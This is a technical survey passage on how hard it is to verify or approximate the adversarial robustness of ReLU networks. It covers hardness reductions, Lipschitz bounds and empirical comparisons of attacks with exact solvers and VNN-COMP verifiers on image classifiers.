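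For example, suppose a triangle has the weights w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3. Separating node 1 from the others gives a cut of weight 2 − 1 = 1, so φ(1, 0, 0) = 1. If w₁₃ is −2 instead, that cut has weight 0 and the other two cuts have weights −1 and −5, so φ is never positive.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a positive cut exists is NP-complete. They note that the hardness of positivity also follows from earlier work by Kulmburg and Althoff on zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. A network with one hidden layer and no constants corresponds to a pair of zonotopes, and it is positive somewhere exactly when one isn't contained in the other.

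Multiplying every input by a positive constant multiplies φ by the same constant, so if φ is positive anywhere, it is positive at points arbitrarily close to the all-zero input. Froese and colleagues conclude that verification is hard on every set of inputs that contains a ball, however small. If the query point is the all-zero input, r0 is 0 when some cut has positive weight and infinite otherwise. This case is rather degenerate because φ is 0 at the query point.

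### From positivity to distortion

Froese and colleagues don't discuss minimum distortion. Their work has consequences for it that take only a few lines to derive, but no later paper appears to state them.

Let F(y) = φ(y) − ½, so that the query point has F = −½ and is no longer on the boundary. If some cut of the v-node graph has positive weight, its weight is at least 1 because all weights are whole numbers. Setting the inputs on the smaller side of that cut to 1 then gives F ≥ ½ at an ℓ1 distance of at most v/2. If no cut has positive weight, F is at most −½ everywhere and r0 is infinite. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves any finite factor on networks with one hidden layer.

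One could object that this only shows how hard it is to recognise networks without adversarial examples, which are unusual. To guarantee an adversarial example, add one input z and one hidden unit:

F(y, z) = φ(y) − ½ + max(0, z − B).

Now any z above B + ½ gives an adversarial example when the other inputs are 0. If no cut has positive weight, φ can only lower the output, so no adversarial example has a smaller distortion and r0 = B + ½. If some cut has positive weight, r0 is still at most v/2. In the triangle with B = 1000, changing w₁₃ from −1 to −2 raises the ℓ1 distortion from 0.5 to 1000.5.

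The constant B can be very large, because 2ᵇ takes only b + 1 digits to write in binary. The reduction therefore stays polynomial when B is slightly above v·2^(Nᶜ), where N is the number of hidden units and c is any fixed constant. So if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r0 within a factor of 2^(Nᶜ), even when an adversarial example always exists. The argument holds in every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞. The far region is at distance B + ½ in all of them, and none of these norms exceeds the ℓ1 norm, so a positive cut still gives an adversarial example within v/2.

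If F is negative at the query point and an adversarial example exists, r0 lies between 2^(−p(n)) and 2^(p(n)), where n is the length of the network's description and p is some polynomial. An algorithm that always returns the lower bound therefore achieves an approximation factor of at most 2^(2p(n)), so the strongest hardness result possible in this case is for a roughly exponential factor.

More computing time may not help a verifier, because the proofs may have to be long. Marro and Lombardi point out that proving the absence of adversarial examples within a given radius is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. In the network above, a proof that r0 exceeds v/2 also proves that no cut has positive weight. So unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt, some of these networks have no short proof of any bound above v/2, even though r0 is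 exponentially large.

### Bounding the weights and the inputs

The set cover networks have small weights and an adversarial example inside the unit box, where every input is between 0 and 1. The network with B has a large constant and may have no nearby adversarial example, which raises the question of how much of the hardness depends on these differences.

Bounding only the inputs changes little, because large weights have the same effect as large distances. Let

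F(y, z) = W·φ(y) − ½ + max(0, z)

for a large number W. Setting z = 1 always gives an adversarial example in the unit box. Without a positive cut, r0 is ½. With one, the inputs on its smaller side need only exceed 1/(2W), so the ℓ1 distortion is at most v/(4W).

Bounding only the weights doesn't help either, since a chain of small weights can produce a large distance. Replace z with inputs z₀, …, z_k and let

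F(y, z) = φ(y) − ½ + max(0, z₀) − max(0, 2z₀ − z₁) − … − max(0, 2z_(k−1) − z_k).

The negative terms are penalties, and avoiding them all means at least doubling the value at each step. Accepting some penalties doesn't help, because z₀ minus all the penalties is never more than z_k/2ᵏ. Without a positive cut, this difference must exceed ½, so z_k must exceed 2^(k−1), which is about 6 × 10²⁹ when k = 100. The new units use only the weights ±1 and 2 and are in the same hidden layer as the rest. The edge weights are also small, since the numbers in Froese and colleagues' reduction can stay polynomial in v.

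Bounding both restores a finite factor. Let a network with one hidden layer have d inputs, N units and weights of at most W in absolute value. Suppose that F is at most −½ at the query point and that some adversarial example differs from that point by at most 1 in each input. The output can't rise faster than N·W² per unit of ℓ1 distance, so r0 is between 1/(2NW²) and d. An algorithm that always returns 1/(2NW²) therefore achieves a factor of at most 2dNW², which is polynomial if W is.

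But no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a logarithmic approximation factor. In the unit-box network above, setting W to a fixed power of N keeps the weights polynomial and gives a gap of 2W/v, so the result rules out approximation factors of every fixed power of N. Even with weights restricted to 0 and ±1, it rules out a factor of N^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0, because many copies of a unit can replace one unit with a large weight.

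| Restriction | ℓ1 distortion without a positive cut | ℓ1 distortion with a positive cut | Factor ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | B + ½ | at most v/2 | exponential |
| unit box | ½ | at most v/(4W) | exponential |
| polynomial weights | between 2^(k−1) and 2ᵏ | at most v/2 | exponential |
| unit box and polynomial weights | ½ | at most v/(4W) | any fixed power of N |

### Why ℓ0 is different

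In ℓ0, the extra input z makes the problem easier. Changing z alone gives an adversarial example, and a change to one input counts as 1 whether its size is 2 or 2¹⁰⁰. The minimum distortion is therefore 1 with or without a positive cut.

If an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, no construction can produce an unlimited gap in ℓ0. An adversarial example changes at least one input and at most d, so r0 is between 1 and d, and an algorithm that always returns 1 is within a factor of d. Without this guarantee, r0 can be infinite, and no finite factor is achievable in ℓ0 either.

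A factor of almost d still cannot be achieved when inputs must stay in the unit box. The construction adds D inputs z₁, …, z_D and the single unit max(0, z₁ + … + z_D − D + 1) to the original φ(y) − ½. Without a positive cut, the sum of the new inputs must exceed D − ½, which is impossible if any of them stays at 0. So r0 is D without a positive cut and at most v/2 with one. Taking D to be a large power of v rules out a factor of d^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

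### What the set cover result still adds

Unlike the published set cover network and its two-layer version, these constructions are not monotone, so raising an input can lower the output. For a monotone network, a single evaluation at the all-ones input decides whether the unit box contains an adversarial example, so the hardness of deciding positivity can't carry over to monotone networks.

For monotone networks, an approximation factor of about d is always achievable in ℓ1, where d is the number of inputs. Within ℓ∞ distance r of the query point x, the output of a monotone network is largest at x + (r, …, r), so binary search on r finds the ℓ∞ distortion to any precision. The ℓ1 distortion is at least as large as the ℓ∞ distortion and at most d times as large, because changing all d inputs by r is a change of ℓ1 norm d·r.

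The reduction from set cover shows that a logarithmic approximation factor is unachievable even in this easier class, and the one from three-level monotone formulas extends this to any fixed power of the logarithm.

### Networks with few inputs

The cut network has one input for every node of the graph, but Froese and colleagues show in their 2025 paper on zonotopes and verification that the difficulty also arises with few inputs. The number of inputs still matters, since when this number, d, is fixed, an algorithm can go through all linear regions of a network with one hidden layer in polynomial time.

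The reduction starts from the multicoloured clique problem. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the question is whether there are k nodes, one of each colour, with an edge between every two. The network has one input per colour, and each input's value represents the choice of a node of that colour.

Each node gets a whole number as its label. The labels form a Sidon set, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, in which all sums of two labels are different, so a sum identifies the pair of nodes. A simple greedy procedure finds such labels for v nodes with none larger than about v³.

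The output is a sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each colour, a penalty function of that colour's input. It is 1 when the input equals the label of a node of that colour and falls to 0 at a distance of ⅛. Despite the name, it adds to the output.
- For each pair of colours, a spike function of the sum of their two inputs. It is 1 when the sum belongs to an edge between these colours and falls to 0 at a distance of ¼.

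Three ReLU units make each peak, in the same way as the tent function in the one-layer set cover network. A graph with v nodes and e edges needs 3(v + e) units, all in one hidden layer. (The paper's piecewise formula for the spikes has a sign error, but the version written with ReLU units is correct.)

No term exceeds 1, so the output is at most k + k(k−1)/2. Setting the inputs to the labels of the nodes in a clique reaches this maximum. If the output is above k + k(k−1)/2 − 1, every term must be positive. Each input is then within ⅛ of some node's label, so the sum of any two inputs is within ¼ of the sum of the two labels. Label sums are whole numbers, so no other spike is close enough to contribute, and the two nodes must share an edge. The chosen nodes therefore form a clique, which means that without a clique the output is at most k + k(k−1)/2 − 1.

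Consider a graph with two red nodes labelled 1 and 2, a green node labelled 4 and a blue node labelled 8. Edges connect 1 to 4, 2 to 8, and 4 to 8. The graph has no clique of size k = 3, but adding an edge between 1 and 8 creates one. The maximum is 6 with such a clique and 5 without, so subtracting 5 makes the output positive only if there is a clique.

| Input (red, green, blue) | Shifted output without edge 1–8 | Shifted output with edge 1–8 |
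|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −5 | −5 |
| (1.5, 4, 8) | −2 | −2 |
| (2, 4, 8) | 0 | 0 |
| (1.05, 4, 8) | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| (1, 4, 8) | 0 | 1 |

The query point is the all-zero input. r0 is infinite without the extra edge, but adding the edge makes it finite. The clique is then at ℓ1 distance 13 from the query point, and the output stays positive if the inputs are lowered from their values at the clique by a total of up to 1/16, so r0 = 13 − 1/16 = 12.9375.

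In general, a clique gives an ℓ1 distortion of at most about k·v³. If there is no clique, adding the unit max(0, z − B) keeps r0 finite but makes it at least B. The exponential hardness therefore holds again, this time for a network with only k + 1 inputs.

Trying every choice of one node per colour takes time of about vᵏ, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis no algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k. Froese and colleagues conclude that the exponent in the running time for positivity must also grow in proportion to the number of inputs, d. The same holds for approximating r0, even within an exponential factor. Going through all the linear regions computes r0 exactly with an exponent proportional to d, so under this hypothesis accepting a rough approximation saves very little time in the worst case.

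An extended version of the paper, from September 2026, covers deeper networks. A network with h hidden layers of n units each has at most about n^(hd) regions. Each additional hidden layer moves the positivity problem at least one level up the W-hierarchy, a series of complexity classes whose first level is W[1]. If the number of layers can grow, positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input.

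### Maximum output and Lipschitz constants

The same constructions rule out approximating two other quantities that verifiers use. One is the largest output over a region. In the shifted clique network, the maximum over a box that contains all the labels is 1 if there is a clique and at most 0 otherwise. Any algorithm that approximates the maximum within a multiplicative factor, however large, would distinguish these cases. Froese and colleagues had proved NP-hardness in the 2024 paper, and the clique network shows that the exponent must grow with the number of inputs for this problem too.

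The other quantity is the Lipschitz constant L, which gives the certified bound r0 ≥ −F(x)/L. Virmaux and Scaman (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it exactly in ℓ2 is NP-hard with one hidden layer. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, studied approximation in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. Their proof starts from the problem of finding the largest set of nodes in a graph with no edges between them, which is among the hardest problems to approximate. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they ruled out an approximation factor of s^(1−c) for every constant c > 0, where s is the length of the network's description.

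Froese and colleagues extend the hardness result to every approximation factor for networks with two hidden layers. They pass the output of the shifted clique network through one more ReLU unit. If there is no clique, the new output is zero everywhere and L is 0. Otherwise L is positive, so any multiplicative approximation of L would show whether a clique exists.

This argument doesn't work with a single hidden layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network is zero everywhere. Their hardness proof for that case creates only a small gap between the two possible values of L. The ratio between them is at least 5.5 to 5 for k = 3, and the guaranteed ratio approaches 1 as k grows. The proof rules out computing L exactly in any ℓp norm, but not approximating it within a constant factor.

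Jordan and Dimakis also give an exact mixed-integer programming algorithm for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, which takes exponential time in the worst case. Stopping it early gives an upper bound on L, and hence a lower bound on r0. They don't expect the algorithm to scale to the largest image classifiers. Even an exact global L can give a poor bound on r0. In the cut network with the extra input z, the output rises at rate 1 once z passes B, so L is at least 1 and the bound is at most ½, while r0 can be B + ½.

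### Deep networks with very few units per layer

Deep networks can also be hard to verify when they are very narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study networks with one input between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of units, the width, in each hidden layer. Verification is easy at width 1, where the output only rises or only falls as the input increases. They prove that verification is NP-complete at width 4. Widths 2 and 3 remain open. The choice of norm makes no difference because all ℓp norms agree on a single input.

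The proof stores an assignment of truth values in one number. Each variable becomes a digit in base 4, with 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false, true) becomes 0.131 in base 4, or 29/64. These digits leave a gap between the numbers that start with 1 and those that start with 3, and the network's output can change within that gap. Binary digits wouldn't work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½ and a ReLU network can't reproduce a jump.

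The network must also handle inputs that aren't valid codes. Bournez and colleagues use a small circuit of width 2 that maps the interval from 0 to 1 to itself. After n repetitions, its output is zero only very close to the 2ⁿ valid codes. The rest of the network reads the digits one at a time and checks the clauses of a 3SAT formula. Checking the clauses can magnify small errors exponentially, so the circuit's output on invalid inputs has to be far enough from zero for the network to reject them.

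If inputs must be valid codes, width 3 is enough for NP-completeness. Bournez and colleagues also show that, at this width, approximating the smallest output within certain constant additive errors is NP-hard. The gap comes from MAX-3SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible. At width 4, the result extends to all inputs between 0 and 1. These additive errors are in the output and don't translate directly into a factor for r0.

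*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a companion paper, shows that a fixed network of width 4, applied repeatedly to its own output, can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A continuous function that maps every input in a convex region to a valid code must map them all to the same code, so the network instead uses one of its four values as a flag for invalid inputs. The flag becomes positive as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero.

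Deciding whether the repeated network can reach a given region is NP-complete if the limit on the number of repetitions is polynomial in the input size. The problem is NEXP-complete (NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP) if the limit is written in binary, and undecidable if there is no limit. At width 6, a version with a margin of error is NP-complete for common smooth activation functions as well. The task in this version is to distinguish networks whose output can come within δ of a target region from networks whose output always stays more than 2δ away.

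## Trained image classifiers

The networks discussed so far were built to make the minimum distortion r0 hard to approximate. The hardness proofs don't show that r0 is hard to approximate for trained networks. Exact solvers can compute r0 for small trained image classifiers. On these classifiers, attacks typically come within a few per cent of r0, while fast certified bounds are too low by a factor of two or three. For larger classifiers, r0 is usually unknown. The main comparisons with exact values also use the ℓ∞ norm, whereas the 2018 theorem uses ℓ1.

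### Certified bounds on small networks

Weng and colleagues published two fast verifiers together with their theorem. The first, Fast-Lin, bounds the input z to each ReLU when the network's input stays in a ball of radius r around the query point. If z can't change sign, the ReLU is linear over that ball. If z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, Fast-Lin bounds max(0, z) between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). For l = −1 and u = 1, the lines are (z + 1)/2 and z/2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a linear function that is never below the output, and a closed formula gives its maximum over the ball. A binary search then finds the largest r for which that maximum rules out an adversarial example. The second verifier, Fast-Lip, bounds how fast the output can change within the ball.

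Comparing these bounds with results from Reluplex shows how loose they are. The comparison uses networks with 20 units per hidden layer, trained on MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each of 100 test images was assigned one wrong class as the target, so r0 here refers to that class alone. The table gives average ℓ∞ distances.

| Hidden layers | Target class | Fast-Lin | Exact r0 | Best attack | r0 ÷ Fast-Lin | Attack ÷ r0 |
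|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second most likely | 0.0191 | 0.0415 | 0.0438 | 2.2 | 1.06 |
| 1 | random | 0.0309 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 | 2.5 | 1.04 |
| 1 | least likely | 0.0448 | 0.1171 | 0.1224 | 2.6 | 1.05 |
| 2 | second most likely | 0.0158 | 0.0423 | 0.0479 | 2.7 | 1.13 |
| 2 | random | 0.0229 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 | 3.0 | 1.19 |
| 2 | least likely | 0.0304 | 0.1045 | 0.1121 | 3.4 | 1.07 |

Weng and colleagues summarise the gap as a factor of 2 to 3, though the largest value is slightly above 3. These are ratios of averages, so the ratio for a single image could be larger. Computing every unit's range with a full linear program is much slower and only reduces the ratios to between 2.1 and 3.2. Most of the gap therefore comes from replacing ReLUs with linear bounds, not from the shortcuts that make Fast-Lin fast.

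The ratios are close to the natural logarithm of the number of hidden units, which is 3.0 for 20 units and 3.7 for 40. The theorem does not explain this match, because it is about the worst case in ℓ1 on large networks.

Fast-Lin took a few milliseconds per image. Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes on networks with one hidden layer, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on networks with two.

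### Larger networks in 2018

Weng and colleagues couldn't compute r0 for larger networks, but they found a certified lower bound with a verifier and an upper bound with an attack. The table shows their results for random target classes, taking the lower bound from the better of the two fast verifiers. CIFAR is a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each.

| Data, hidden layers × units | Certified, ℓ1 | Attack, ℓ1 | Attack ÷ certified, ℓ1 | Attack ÷ certified, ℓ∞ | ln of hidden units |
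|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 1,024 | 5.10 | 17.3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 2.60 | 17.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| MNIST, 3 × 1,024 | 1.58 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 15.8 | 8.0 |
| CIFAR, 4 × 2,048 | 1.19 | 21.6 | 18.2 | 13.8 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR, 5 × 2,048 | 0.72 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 20.7 | 9.2 |
| CIFAR, 6 × 1,024 | 0.86 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 16.3 | 8.7 |

In ℓ1, the gap exceeds ln n on the four deepest networks. That doesn't mean r0 is hard to approximate on them, since r0 could lie anywhere in the bracket. On the small networks, the attacks were much closer to r0 than the certified bounds. If the same holds here, most of the gap comes from loose certified bounds, but these experiments can't confirm it.

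### Attacks compared with exact distances

Marro and Lombardi made a much larger comparison in 2023. The only similar study they knew of had tested one attack on 90 MNIST images. They sampled about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR10, the ten-class version of CIFAR, and trained three small networks per dataset, each in three ways. The networks have about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. All have one hidden layer except CIFAR10 C, which has two.

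They first ran seven attacks on every image and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. Six of the attacks search systematically, and the seventh adds random noise. They then gave the distance to this example to MIPVerify, an exact solver that uses 0/1 variables for the states of the ReLUs, as an upper limit to speed up its search. Because rounding errors could make the limit slightly too small, they raised it by 5%, and by more if the solver found no solution. If a first run of two minutes didn't determine the minimum distance, a second could take up to two hours. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

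Marro and Lombardi dropped every image on which MIPVerify crashed in at least one setting, which left 2,241 MNIST and 2,269 CIFAR10 images. They then left out of the results the cases where the solver hadn't proved its distance optimal, which averaged 11.95% for MNIST and 16.30% for CIFAR10.

On the remaining cases, the attacks overestimated r0 by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR10, or 4.65% and 2.04% with faster attack settings. The overestimate varied somewhat between networks, as the table shows for the slower settings. Each cell lists the results for standard training, adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and stability training. Stability training adds a penalty for undecided ReLUs to adversarial training and removes small weights.

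| Network | Hidden units | Cases solved exactly | Mean overestimate by attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 100 | 95.4%, 99.6%, 82.5% | 1.5%, 2.5%, 2.1% |
| MNIST B | 256 | 74.6%, 85.7%, 75.6% | 3.4%, 4.3%, 4.8% |
| MNIST C | 288 | 86.2%, 97.3%, 95.6% | 4.5%, 8.8%, 4.8% |
| CIFAR10 A | 1,800 | 81.2%, 82.5%, 92.7% | 1.6%, 4.4%, 0.3% |
| CIFAR10 B | 980 | 56.3%, 58.9%, 81.7% | 1.4%, 3.2%, 1.4% |
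| CIFAR10 C | 464 | 100%, 100%, 100% | 2.1%, 3.1%, 2.4% |

Compared with standard training, adversarial training made the attacks less accurate on all six networks. It also raised the share of cases the solver finished, except on CIFAR10 C, where that share was already 100%. So adversarial training can make r0 easier to compute exactly but harder to estimate with an attack.

The attack distance is also a good predictor of the exact distance, r0. A linear formula predicts r0 from the attack distance with an average R² above 0.99, so a user could correct for most of the overestimation. The correction is less reliable at the extremes. For the adversarially trained version of MNIST A, Marro and Lombardi fitted a line intended to lie above 99% of the exact distances, but on new images it lay above only about 90% of them.

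### What complete verifiers can solve in 2026

Given enough time, a complete verifier always decides whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares complete verifiers and some incomplete ones on shared problems and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks, or sets of related problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks.

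The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, starts with linear bounds similar to those of Fast-Lin and tightens them by gradient ascent. If they are still too loose for a proof, it picks an undecided ReLU and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, each with tighter bounds. It keeps splitting until it has certified every case, found an adversarial example or run out of time. In the main track it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

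| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 inputs, 300 hidden units | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | image inputs, 7 layers of 250 units | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Challenging Certified Training | convolutional image classifiers | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |

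Reluplex could take hours on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden units and give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Three tools now solve each of the 186 ACAS Xu problems within two minutes. Tools can also handle some networks with millions of parameters, but a fifth of the CIFAR100 problems remained unsolved.

These results don't give approximation ratios. Each problem fixes a radius ε, so a definite answer shows only whether r0 is above or below ε, and a timeout doesn't show even that. The benchmarks also aren't random samples. The CIFAR100 benchmark, for example, excludes the images that a basic linear bound could certify.

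The results show that the difficulty on these image classifiers lies in finding proofs, which is what the stronger tools add. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs a standard gradient attack and then computes linear bounds, without splitting cases. On CIFAR100 it found 33 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs, partly because of the filtering. On the certified-training benchmark it found all 11 known counterexamples and again no proofs. On ACAS Xu, however, it found only 38 of the 47 counterexamples, so a simple attack can miss adversarial examples even when a network has only five inputs.

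Another 2026 benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks deliberately built to have counterexamples that standard gradient attacks have trouble finding. It is meant to catch verifiers that wrongly claim a proof when no attack succeeds.

### Images that stay undecided

A separate experiment in the report better shows how often verification fails. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them robust and easy to certify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with ε measured in ℓ∞ and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs (2,994) timed out.

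The rate depends heavily on the network and the radius. At ε = 2/255, it was 6.58% for the narrower of two CIFAR10 classifiers and 14.33% for the wider one. At ε = 8/255, it was about 1.3% for both widths, although those classifiers are also much less accurate.

At the smaller radius, the verifier times out too often to determine which classifier is more robust. It certified 66.04% of the images for the narrower classifier and 60.28% for the wider one. If every undecided image were robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, reversing the order. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for research on certifiably robust networks.

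### Certifying the set cover network

No one appears to have tested the same tools on the published set cover network, in ℓ1 from the all-zero input, but the network is simple enough to work through by hand. Its output is positive exactly when the sets with inputs above 1 − 1/d form a cover, and r0 is (1 − 1/d)·t0.

The simplest verifier tracks an interval of possible values for each unit. Within ℓ1 distance r, each input can range from −r to r. The inputs share a total budget of r, but the verifier treats their intervals as independent and so allows every input to equal r at once. The output is then positive once r exceeds 1 − 1/d, so the certified radius is 1 − 1/d and the approximation ratio is t0.

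This assumes that the verifier treats each maximum and minimum as one operation. If it is given only the ReLU formula max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a), it also does not account for both occurrences of a being the same number. In the three-element example, this reduces the certified radius from ⅔ to 1/9, while r0 is 4/3.

Linear bounds take the shared budget into account, but they don't help here. Suppose a verifier computes the maxima and minima exactly and replaces only the rounding gates, each with the smallest convex region that contains its graph. Once r exceeds 1 − 1/d, the gate can be positive at u = r. The region then includes a line that rises from zero at u = 1/d to that positive value, so the verifier may count any input slightly above 1/d as chosen. Choosing a smallest cover takes only about t0/d, which is within the budget unless the cover needs every set. In the three-element example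 with r = 0.7, the verifier can't rule out the input (0.35, 0.35, 0), although the network's true output there is 0. So this verifier also stops certifying at r = 1 − 1/d.

A global Lipschitz constant gives an even weaker bound. The output starts at −1/d and rises by at most 1 per unit of ℓ1 distance, so this method certifies an ℓ1 distance of only 1/d.

| Method | Certified radius | Ratio, three-element example | Ratio, string instance with k = 10 |
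|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 1/d | 4 | 10,220 |
| Intervals or convex gates | 1 − 1/d | 2 | 10 |
| Minimum fractional cover, from the list of sets | (1 − 1/d) × its weight | 1.33 | 5.0 |

A complete verifier can improve on these bounds by splitting each gate into "chosen" and "not chosen". In the three-element example, this quickly certifies a radius of 1.3, since choosing one set uses ⅔ and leaves too little for another. For the string instance, a radius just below r0 allows nine chosen sets. An interval-based verifier that checks each combination of nine sets would have to check about 3 × 10²¹ cases. Better branching rules and symmetry can reduce this number, but no efficient rule can keep it polynomial on all instances unless P = NP.

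### Attacking the set cover network

A gradient attack from the all-zero input makes progress at first, then stalls. All gates start out equal, and gradient software usually breaks such a tie by following one of the tied values. The attack therefore raises one set's input, which increases the values for the elements in that set. The minimum then comes from an element outside the set, so the attack raises another input. Eventually every element belongs to a set whose input is at least 1/d. The output is then exactly zero and stays there if any input rises slightly. The gradient is also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

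In the three-element example, this happens at (⅓, ⅓, 0), halfway to r0. Both nonzero inputs have to double before the output becomes positive. A single very large step could cross the flat region, but most of the iterative attacks in Marro and Lombardi's experiments used step sizes of 0.01 or less.

Random starting points are unlikely to help. If each input of the string instance is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, on average one of the 1,023 inputs exceeds 1 − 1/d, but a cover needs at least ten such inputs. The chance of getting ten or more is about one in nine million, and even then the chosen sets might not form a cover.

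An attack works much better if it starts from an adversarial input. It can start at the all-ones input, which is always adversarial, and set coordinates to zero one at a time as long as the output stays positive. It can then lower the remaining coordinates to just above 1 − 1/d. On the string instance, this always finds r0, because covers correspond to sets of strings that span all k-bit strings, and removing redundant strings always leaves exactly k. The Brendel and Bethge attack, one of the seven in the 2023 pool, also starts from an adversarial input and moves along the boundary toward the query point.

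This approach has no good guarantee in general. Suppose the available sets are the whole universe and each of its n elements separately. If the attack removes the whole universe first, it ends up with n sets where one would do. On the string instance, a simple attack is exact and the usual certified bounds are far too low, as they often are on trained networks. There are other instances, such as the one above, where the attack is inaccurate too.

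### Comparing the networks feature by feature

The set cover network differs from a trained classifier in several ways, and not all of them matter for hardness.

In the set cover network, each input is either connected to an element or not, with no weights in between, while training usually gives every connection its own real-valued weight. But some trained networks also have simple weights. VNN-COMP includes traffic-sign classifiers with weights of +1 and −1, though they use sign functions instead of ReLUs. They reach 81.5% to 96.5% accuracy on German road signs.

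The string instance with k = 10 has 1,023 inputs and over half a million hidden units, and the instances behind the 0.99 ln n result have an even higher ratio of hidden units to inputs. Marro and Lombardi's MNIST networks have 784 inputs and at most 288 hidden units. ACAS Xu is closer to the set cover network, with 60 hidden units per input, yet verifiers now solve it completely. Having many hidden units per input isn't enough to make a network hard to verify, especially when it has as few as five inputs.

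**Distance to the boundary.** In ℓ∞, the nearest adversarial example for the set cover network changes some inputs by 1 − 1/d, almost the whole range from 0 to 1. For Weng and colleagues' small MNIST networks, r0 averages between 0.04 and 0.12, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. Many small changes to different pixels can add up in a trained network, whereas small changes have no effect on the set cover network and a few large ones are needed. The difference is less clear in ℓ1, where the attack distance is about 17 for the MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and r0 is about 10 for the string instance.

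**Flat regions.** For the string instance, the output is exactly zero except on less than one nine-millionth of the unit cube's volume. The experiments give no evidence that trained classifiers have such large flat regions around test images. Marro and Lombardi report that DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly follows a linear approximation of the classifier, gives adequate results after very few evaluations, so the slope near a test image is usually informative.

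The flat region comes from the rounding gates, but the version without those gates has the same approximation threshold, so the flat region doesn't explain why the set cover problem is hard. On that version, a gradient attack would reach a cover, but it might choose n small sets instead of one large one.

The set cover network's output is −1/d at the query point and only 1/d when the inputs of a smallest cover equal 1. Small margins cause problems in practice when computers round numbers. In the 2026 competition, the organisers gave full points for counterexamples whose outputs missed the required condition by up to 0.0001, but didn't treat these as proof that another tool was wrong. On the set cover network, any such tolerance accepts every point in the flat region. The region's nearest point is at ℓ1 distance t0/d, closer than r0 by a factor of d − 1. On a network whose output crosses zero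 at a steady slope, the same tolerance would hardly change the distance.

**Undecided ReLUs.** At the all-zero input of the string instance, every comparison in the maxima and minima is an exact tie. An arbitrarily small change to the input can break each tie in either direction, so 523,775 of the 525,821 units are undecided at every positive radius. The gate units also become undecided as the radius grows, and all units are undecided once it exceeds 1 − 1/d. There is no reason to expect so many exact ties in a trained network.

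Still, undecided units affect trained networks too. Weng and colleagues note that units in the last layers of deep networks are often undecided, which makes Fast-Lip's bounds very loose. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect by rewriting trained networks to compute the same function with more undecided units. The distortion r0 doesn't change, but verification becomes harder. So the difficulty of verification depends partly on how a network computes its function, not only on where the decision boundary lies.

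### Training for easier verification

If undecided units cause much of the difficulty, training networks to have fewer of them might help. Marro and Lombardi's stability training is designed to do this. Compared with plain adversarial training, it raised the share of cases solved exactly from 58.9% to 81.7% on CIFAR10 B and from 82.5% to 92.7% on CIFAR10 A. But it lowered the share on all three MNIST networks, with the largest drop on MNIST A, from 99.6% to 82.5%. Marro and Lombardi used the same training settings for every network of a dataset, so better tuning might have changed these results.

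The gains on CIFAR10 also came with lower accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR10 B was 55.8% with standard training, 51.4% with adversarial training and 37.3% with stability training.

Adversarial training alone can raise certified bounds considerably. It raised Weng and colleagues' average certified ℓ∞ radius for random targets from 0.022 to 0.173 on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, while accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.3%. They don't give the exact r0 for these networks, so the increase could come from a larger r0, a tighter bound or both.

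### Exact values exist only where solvers finish

The good ratios on small networks come from selected cases. Weng and colleagues could run Reluplex only on MNIST networks with fewer than 100 units. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. Their standard CIFAR10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of test images correctly, far below what larger networks achieve.

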